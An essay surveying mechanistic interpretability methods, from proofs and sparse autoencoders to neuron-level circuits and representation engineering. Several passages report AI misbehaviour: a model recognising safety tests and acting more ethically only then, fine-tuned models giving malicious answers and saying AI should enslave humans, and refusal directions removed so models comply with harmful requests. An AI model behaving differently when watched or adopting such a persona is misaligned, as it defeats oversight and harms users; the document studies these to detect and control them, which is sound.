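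Part of this explanation shortens the proof enormously. Because the attention layer only mixes the numbers it reads, a network that handles certain simple sequences correctly must also handle the more varied ones. For the sequence 5, 9, 20, 7, for example, it is enough to check sequences that combine 20 and 7 with 5 alone or with 9 alone. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further, but the guarantee gets weaker:

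| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also replace some calculations with worst-case estimates | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the accuracy the proof guarantees falls as the proof gets shorter, because a shorter proof has to assume the worst case for everything it skips. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and some guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because an explanation has to be both accurate and simple to score well.

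The method has already shown some explanations to be incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, each with supporting evidence, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They then found structure in the weights that both teams had missed, and their own explanation combines the two earlier ones. It gave a proof three times faster than trying every input, and for 45 per cent of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. For the other 55 per cent, either the explanation or the proof still needs improving.

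Small errors are the main difficulty in applying the method to larger networks. An explanation never fits the weights exactly, and the remainder looks like noise. In practice, the noise in different parts of a network mostly doesn't add up, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that it does. If each of ten steps could make a quantity 10 per cent too large, the final result could be about 2.6 times its true value, even if the real error is tiny. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, their worst-case estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small.

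Interaction also makes proofs longer. A proof could check twenty features one at a time if each had a separate effect, but it would have to check about a million combinations if any combination might behave in its own way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this added length in a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, finds features across several layers at once. The aim is to generate proofs from the crosscoder automatically, because until now researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task.

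One error term in such a proof measures how much features interact by acting on the same neuron. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty for this interaction. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the performance preserved by the full set of features, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. So the amount of interaction depends partly on which features one chooses to describe. The proofs give a useful guarantee for a single layer of neurons, but the errors for the whole model are still so large that the proofs guarantee nothing about it.

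*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find a circuit and prove that it agrees with the full network throughout a continuous range of inputs. This guarantee is narrower than one about all inputs, but it covers more than a list of tested examples.

Proofs of accuracy also need an exact definition of the right answer. This is easy to give for adding numbers or finding the largest one, but nobody has one for which requests a chatbot should refuse. The method is therefore better for showing how long explanations need to be than for explaining why a chatbot refuses a request.

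### Agents that nobody can predict without running them

Some people who work on AI safety argue that understanding a model's insides would not help much even if it were possible. They apply the idea of computational irreducibility to AI agents. There is often no shortcut to predicting an ecosystem's future, because each change alters the conditions for the next. They think an agent that acts in the world and responds to what happens is similar, so the only reliable way to find out what it will do in an environment is to run it there.

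The usual reply is that nobody needs to predict everything an agent will do. An ordinary player can't predict a chess program's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how the program works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers could discover something important about an agent without knowing its next thousand actions. For example, they might find that it computes whether it is in a test and that its behaviour depends on the result.

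Defenders of the argument answer that the facts people most want to know may not be of this kind. Whether an agent intends to deceive someone could depend on many small details, and a sign of deception found in tests could be absent in a new situation. This is a reasonable worry about relying on such signs, but it doesn't follow from irreducibility. Even when no shortcut can predict a system's full behaviour, many of its properties can still be easy to establish. The R pentomino is hard to predict, but anyone can see from the rules that it won't produce a live cell a hundred squares away within fifty steps, since its influence spreads by at most one square per step.

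Irreducibility is also about prediction, while the argument from emergence is about explanation. Ecologists often can't predict what an invading species will do, but they can work out afterwards why the native species declined. Researchers can also explain an agent's decision afterwards, and they have better records than ecologists do.

### Whether there is always something to understand

Explaining larger networks from their weights will work only if they contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that they do, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a network that has learned to generalise, that is, to handle cases it was not trained on. The weak form is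 that they can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but which no explanation could make clear to a human.

A network can memorise random answers, but it can only get new cases right if it has picked up some pattern. This is the reason for optimism, because a pattern allows a shorter description. The addition network fits this, since its procedure became easier to see as the memorised answers disappeared. But a shorter description is not always easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out with the example of a compressed computer file.

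Ayonrinde and Jaburi also compare human understanding to general-purpose computers, any of which can imitate any other given enough time and memory. Perhaps people with enough time, notes and good explanations could understand any intelligence of a comparable kind. But a person can imitate a computation step by step without understanding it, which weakens the comparison. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument that the principle is true, and they ask others to define it more precisely and then prove or refute it.

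In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, however, Google DeepMind researcher Nguyen (2026) writes that networks carry out distributed computations for which "no succinct or human-comprehensible description may exist". Questions in the older sciences usually belong to a definite level, such as the atom or the cell, but with a neural network it is often unclear whether to look for the answer in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training process or the data. Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour equally well. Nguyen suggests that if no understandable description exists, researchers may need standards of knowledge that demand less interpretability.

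This is also a conjecture, as the word "may" indicates. The multiplication networks are a reason not to accept it too quickly, since their procedure seemed messy until somebody reordered the numbers. But they are weak evidence for optimism about large models, because mathematicians had understood circles, remainders and powers for centuries before anyone looked for them in a network. A harder test would be a network that has learned a pattern people could discover and understand only by studying that network.

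## Explanations of large language models from neurons, circuits and weights

Nobody has explained a large language model as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained the network that does modular addition. But researchers have explained how large language models produce some individual answers, and have labeled very many of the models' internal parts. For about three years, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to label, but in late 2026 several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

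### More concepts than neurons

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if every neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. Superposition avoids this limit by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed ratio of neuron activations, such as one neuron being twice as active as another. A network can have many more directions than neurons if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly.

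For example, two neurons can represent five concepts. The two activations fix a point on a plane, and the concepts get five directions spaced 72 degrees apart. When a concept is present, it moves the point one unit in its direction. To check for a concept, a later neuron measures how far the point lies in that concept's direction:

| Concepts present | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
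|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, a neuron that activates only for readings above 0.31 identifies the right concept. In the second row, the same threshold would select concept 2, which is absent, and miss the two that are present. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time, as most topics are in most texts.

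Even if concept 1 lies exactly along the first neuron, that neuron's activation also changes when any of the other four concepts appears. Researchers thought they saw this in real networks. In one image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Early measurements were discouraging too. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two from 2023. At Anthropic, a rater scored how interpretable a small language model's neurons were, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

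### What sparse autoencoders recover and lose

If superposition is the problem, the obvious remedy is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

*f* = *g*(*W*₁*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *c*

Here *x* is the list of activations at one place in the model, and *f* is a much longer list of features. The function *g* sets most of the features to zero, and *x̂* is an approximation of *x* rebuilt from the few that remain. Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, *b* and *c* to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible while keeping most of *f* at zero. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. In the two-neuron example above, an ideal autoencoder would find the five directions.

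The method finds many features that people can recognise. Anthropic applied it to a one-layer model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Some of the many interpretable features found in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed relevant to safety.

Autoencoders also lose a lot of information. One can measure the loss by feeding *x̂* back into the model in place of *x* and seeing how much worse its predictions get. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate was for replacing the activations at one layer, whereas studying a circuit means replacing them at several. Leo Gao, who has worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, basically agreed. Neel Nanda also thought the point seemed right, but found it difficult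 to convert the loss into computation and said that nobody knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

Features also have faults, including splitting and absorption. In absorption, a feature for words beginning with S may, for example, not activate on "snake" because a separate feature for snakes covers that case. Anyone relying on the first feature's label would then be wrong about when it is active.

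A plausible label isn't strong evidence either, because sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for false positives. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and to test it against specific alternative explanations.

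### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't say how they produce an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for finding out:

1. They train a relative of the autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the activations that enter a layer of neurons and learns to imitate what the neurons add. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one.
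2. They put these features in place of the neurons, which gives a "replacement model". For a test model with 18 layers, the largest version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80 per cent sure.
3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add back whatever the features got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. The output now matches exactly.
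4. They draw an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens.
5. They remove the least important nodes. This typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand.

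An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by a weight. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 1.5 and its weight to a Texas feature is 2, the arrow has a strength of 3. The strengths of all the arrows into the Texas feature add up to its total input because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. On another prompt, the attention patterns differ, so the arrows may differ too. A graph is therefore local to one prompt, as an analysis of variance is local to one population.

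Holding attention fixed also leaves out part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph traces each of these letters to its word but shows almost no effect from "National". They suspect that "National" matters mainly by influencing where the model attends. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published an extension of the method that explains attention patterns in terms of features.

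Lindsey and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. They found that when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it gets to "Austin" by way of Texas. They tested this by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features less active but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

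A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that last result, so the model must use something like "Texas" as an intermediate step. But the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so the two-step account is correct but incomplete.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples are selected successes. A quarter is still far more than we would expect if the argument from emergence were right, because then nobody could explain any decision this way. The other three quarters are harder to interpret, because a graph can fail when the transcoder misses a feature or when the important computation happens in attention, and neither kind of failure is evidence about emergence.

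### Splitting the weights

A transcoder imitates a network using different components, so its graphs don't show which of the network's weights to change. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them. Its researchers have therefore tried to divide the weights into meaningful parts.

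Suppose a layer receives two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. We can describe it by its four weights, 3, 1, 1 and 3, or as two components. One computes the sum, *x*₁ + *x*₂, and adds twice that to both outputs. The other computes the difference, *x*₁ − *x*₂, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. If the two inputs are equal, the difference is zero, and we could delete the second component without changing the result. But deleting any one of the four original weights would change it, unless both inputs are zero. So for equal inputs, the description in terms of sums and differences is shorter, although it covers the same weights.

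Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for components of this kind automatically. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, has four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
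- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third requirement guards against errors that cancel out. Removing either of two components alone might do damage while removing both does none, so anyone who always removed both would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations of removals, while VPD searches for the most harmful ones and trains the components to withstand them.

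Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Most of the components had recognisable functions. In the attention layers, which are hard to take apart with other methods, a typical component was spread over several attention heads. One pair of components together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model that helps to predict words for emotions, and the model changed as they had expected. The explanation therefore passed a practical test at a level where, according to the argument from emergence, explanation is impossible. However, the model is tiny by current standards, and the method assumes that a network uses different parts of itself on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

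Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the idea to larger models by linking each component of a weight matrix to a feature that it reads or writes. Training then only has to match the output of that one matrix, instead of following the effects through the rest of the model. They compared their method with VPD using an "intruder" test, in which a language model is given four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one, and has to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, the new method scored 62 per cent and VPD scored 20 per cent, which is the rate expected from guessing.

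The new method also recovered a known circuit in GPT-2 small, an older model. The circuit's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One component detects that a name has occurred twice, and a later one uses this to avoid repeating that name.

Cao and colleagues work at a larger scale but with looser requirements. They dropped VPD's third requirement because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. They also train the components to reproduce what a matrix does on typical text, without requiring them to add up to its weights. Their largest model was Qwen-3-8B, with eight billion weights, but they compared methods on only one of its matrices. Nobody has yet decomposed all the weights of a model that size.

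### Neurons reconsidered

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, came to doubt that all these substitutes for neurons were necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring a layer's output, in which the contributions of its neurons are already mixed together. Using each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

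Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They set every neuron outside a proposed circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

In this formula, *m* is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If *m* is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 for nothing, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1.

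Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas question. Automatic tracing picked out 257 neurons, which they interpreted using labels from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had described every neuron in the model with the help of another model. Arora and colleagues chose 23 neurons whose labels seemed especially meaningful, and these fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. On 50 similar questions, turning down a single neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital. Two different methods found the same steps in two different models, which is reassuring, although Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for.

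In October 2026, Cammarata went much further and argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit first used to illustrate it, in the image network InceptionV1. A car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, apparently stored there for later use. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

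Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This contradicts the theory of superposition, which predicts that the small versions would pack unrelated concepts together.

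For language models, Cammarata bases his estimates on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

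Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one and gradually extended it. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation is convincing when somebody has watched the neuron change during training. Without that history, a rater who expects a connection can probably find one between almost any two things, so a count of "related" jobs is weak evidence unless the descriptions also predict something.

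In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model distinguished passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions, say, Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. When the neuron was switched off, putting the strong estimated activations back into the network repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

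Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something connected with the fact.

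Their second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, asked whether neurons are useful for safety work:

| Task | How neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples |
| Steering a model's behaviour | About as well as methods that need training |
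| Auditing a model that somebody has trained further | They helped the auditor find hidden behaviours |

For the audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. They also examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested only a model's answers could easily miss this.

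### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Critics of this revival mostly accept that individual neurons are more readable than people had thought, but they doubt how much that explains. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations among the neurons they tested, which raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. With a ten-word label for each neuron, an account of one token in the largest model would run to nearly three million words.

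This is consistent with the finding that 200 neurons control verb agreement, because the two numbers measure different things. Explaining why a model preferred "are" to "is" requires only the neurons that affect the relative likelihood of those two words. Keeping the model's predictions almost unchanged also requires all the neurons that make "were", "have" and thousands of other words more or less likely. Most questions people ask about a model's decision are of the first kind, such as why it refused instead of answering. Even so, Arora and colleagues write that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built an automated system that groups and describes the neurons, which they say largely deals with the problem.

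A small rise in average loss can also hide large changes on a few tokens. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the average loss is 2, so a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058. If the rise is spread evenly, each correct token becomes about 6 per cent less likely. If it all falls on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens rises by 5.8, and they become about 330 times less likely. The average loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the omitted neurons were essential for a few tokens.

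In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work on neurons but points out that researchers took up mechanistic interpretability to explain, and if possible anticipate, harmful behaviour that nobody had expected. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it in a rare situation unlike anything in the text researchers used.

Correct labels for two directions in a model's activations are not always enough to predict what the two will do together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He trained pairs of vectors that each worked for one task but, when added together, steered the model towards an unrelated one. He also trained a single vector that steered the model towards four different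 tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. Because Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, his results don't show how often a model's own features do.

This is an interaction, and it is the best evidence in this research for the first premise of the argument from emergence. It doesn't support the second premise, because the effect of the two vectors results from the model's weights, and anyone can trace it by running the model. An advantage of neurons over transcoder features is that they need no error nodes, since keeping all the neurons and the attention layers gives the model's exact answer. Anything the labels leave unexplained must therefore lie in how the neurons are connected and what they do together.

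Correctly labeling every transistor in the processor that Jonas and Kording studied would not explain how it runs *Donkey Kong*. An engineer would still have to work out that some of the transistors form an adder, and that the game uses the adder to move a barrel. Most published circuits for language models concern a single word, such as a verb or the name of a capital city. If an agent works on a task for an afternoon and then deletes the wrong file, it has produced many thousands of tokens, each with its own circuit. To explain the deletion, researchers would have to combine those circuits into a few steps that a person can follow, and they have no reliable way to do that from the neurons alone. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

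## Explanations of language models from higher-level descriptions

An agent that deletes the wrong file after an afternoon's work has used many thousands of circuits, but explaining the mistake may require only a few broad facts about the agent, such as which folder it was treating as a backup. Some researchers therefore look for such facts first and study neurons later or not at all. Most of them still measure activations, so they differ from circuit researchers mainly in which variables they look for.

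### Studying a model as meteorologists study weather

In an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could sum up terabytes of weights. They recommend that AI researchers start from higher-level patterns, as meteorologists and psychologists do. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to look for rules at the level where the most stays constant.

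They also doubt that a model's reasoning always consists of steps a person could follow. Drivers often can't say why they took one parking space rather than the one beside it, because too many small influences affected the choice. And they think mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to handle one task. Those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

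The parking example shows that people have poor access to their own brains, but researchers can record every activation in a network. The comparison with weather is better, but it supports combining levels of explanation. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, using equations that physicists derived from mechanics and thermodynamics. So meteorologists have a manageable set of variables, laws for how these change, and an account of why the laws hold. Researchers who study language models from the top down have found some useful variables but hardly any laws.

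Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that removing entire layers often changes a model's behavior very little. This is a reason to leave some details out of an explanation, as the explanation of Putnam's peg leaves out the positions of its atoms. But the finding doesn't show that an explanation with those details would fail.

### Representation engineering

The method Hendrycks and Hiscott favour is representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot represents the danger of a request. A simple version of the method has five steps:

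1. Write two sets of prompts that differ mainly in that respect, such as questions about making poison from garden plants and questions about making tea from them.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer, for instance at the last token of each prompt.
3. Subtract the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the dangerous ones. The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of activations.
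4. To read the concept in a new prompt with activations *x*, multiply each number in *d* by the matching number in *x* and add up the products. This gives the reading *d* · *x*.
5. To steer the model, replace *x* with *x* + *αd* while it runs. A positive *α* strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

With two neurons, the average activations might be (3, 1) for dangerous prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, so *d* is (2, −1). The two averages have readings of 5 and 0, so a natural dividing line is 2.5, halfway between them. A new prompt with activations (4, 1) has a reading of 7 and counts as dangerous. If we subtract *d* once, the activations become (2, 2) and the reading falls to 2, which counts as harmless.

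In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to study refusals in 13 open chatbots. In each one they found a single direction that separated harmful from harmless requests. When they removed it from the activations, the models mostly complied with requests they would normally refuse, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. A short explanation of a refusal is therefore that the request moved the network's activations along that direction, and that the network would probably have complied otherwise. This says more than "something made it refuse", because the direction comes from a contrast between kinds of request. But the explanation still depends partly on the effect it explains, since Arditi and colleagues chose among candidate directions by testing how well each controlled refusals.

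Steering has also solved a practical problem in safety testing. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing safety tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing the idea of being in a test from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

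Such a direction is a feature, so representation engineering and sparse autoencoders look for the same kind of thing. Representation engineering works from the top down, with a researcher picking a concept and then finding its direction. Sparse autoencoders work from the bottom up, since training picks the directions and a researcher works out afterwards what they represent. Nanda, Engels and colleagues found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought of, but preferred a purpose-built set of examples when they already knew what they wanted to study. Both methods need the model's activations, so someone who has only the chat window can't use them.

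### A narrow fault and a bad character

The strongest example of a higher-level explanation comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code. But it also gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means roughly that nobody had trained for it or expected it, which is different from both strong and weak emergence.

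They measured it with eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and compared several kinds of training data:

| What the model learned to write | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without telling the user | About 20% |
| Secure code for similar requests | Practically none |
| Insecure code that the user wanted for a class on security | Practically none |

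On a longer list of questions fixed in advance, the first model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

The third row matters most because its model learned to produce the same faulty code as the first model but stayed well behaved, so the code alone can't be the cause. The two sets of training data differ in what the code suggests about its author. Someone who quietly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably malicious, but giving the same code to a teacher is helpful.

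A possible explanation is that the model took on a bad character. A language model learns from text by all sorts of people, and representing what sort of person is writing helps it predict what comes next. Training on secretly insecure code could strengthen its representation of a malicious writer, which then affects its answers on every subject. If this is right, training on other kinds of covert harm should have the same effect, something inside the model should correspond to the character, and weakening it should reduce the misbehaviour.

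Later studies support all three predictions. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same broad effect by fine-tuning small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The worst models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They also found a direction for misalignment in one fine-tuned model, and removing that direction from models fine-tuned on different data stopped most of their misaligned behaviour.

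Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined GPT-4o's internal activity, which Betley's team could not do. They compared the activity of a sparse autoencoder's features before and after fine-tuning, selected those that had increased most, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

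Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the search for such directions. A language model takes a short description of a trait, such as evil, flattery or making up facts, and writes contrasting instructions. The difference between the activations these instructions produce gives a "persona vector". Models showed more of a trait the further fine-tuning had shifted them along its vector, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

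A list of changed weights could not do the same job by itself. Turner and Soligo's teams produced emergent misalignment by adding one very simple component to one layer of a model with 14 billion weights. The component consists of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, about 19,000 numbers altogether, and changes the layer's output by

*b*(*a* · *x*)

It therefore measures how far the activations *x* lie along one direction and adds another direction in proportion. Since nothing else differs between the good and the bad model, these numbers and the original weights fully determine the change in behaviour. But reading the 19,000 numbers would not reveal why a model that gives bad medical advice also writes that it wants to rule the world. To explain that, one has to find out what the later layers do with the added direction. A good summary is that it makes the model write like a malicious character.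 This summary also covers models trained on quite different data, whose numbers would be different.

But someone with a really malicious character would presumably not give a decent answer four times out of five. The summary also doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave bad answers 20 per cent of the time and some smaller models did so much less often. Several of the other features that Miles Wang and colleagues found concerned sarcasm and satire, so "a bad character" may cover several ways of writing that all lead to bad answers.

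### Activations turned into text

With representation engineering, researchers have to know which concept they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected ones, but somebody then has to label them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that avoids both problems by turning activations directly into text. It uses three copies of a language model:

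1. The first copy, which stays unchanged, reads some text, and the researchers take its activations at one token and one layer.
2. The second, the verbaliser, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
3. The third, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the original activations.

Training rewards the verbaliser for writing paragraphs from which the reconstructor can recover the activations. It uses no correct descriptions of the activations, because nobody knows what they mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variation recovered, so always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. They first train both copies on another model's summaries of the text before the chosen token, which gives scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises the scores to between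 0.6 and 0.8.

The paragraphs could score highly without meaning what they seem to mean, because the two copies could have developed a private code in which, say, the order of the sentences carried information. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

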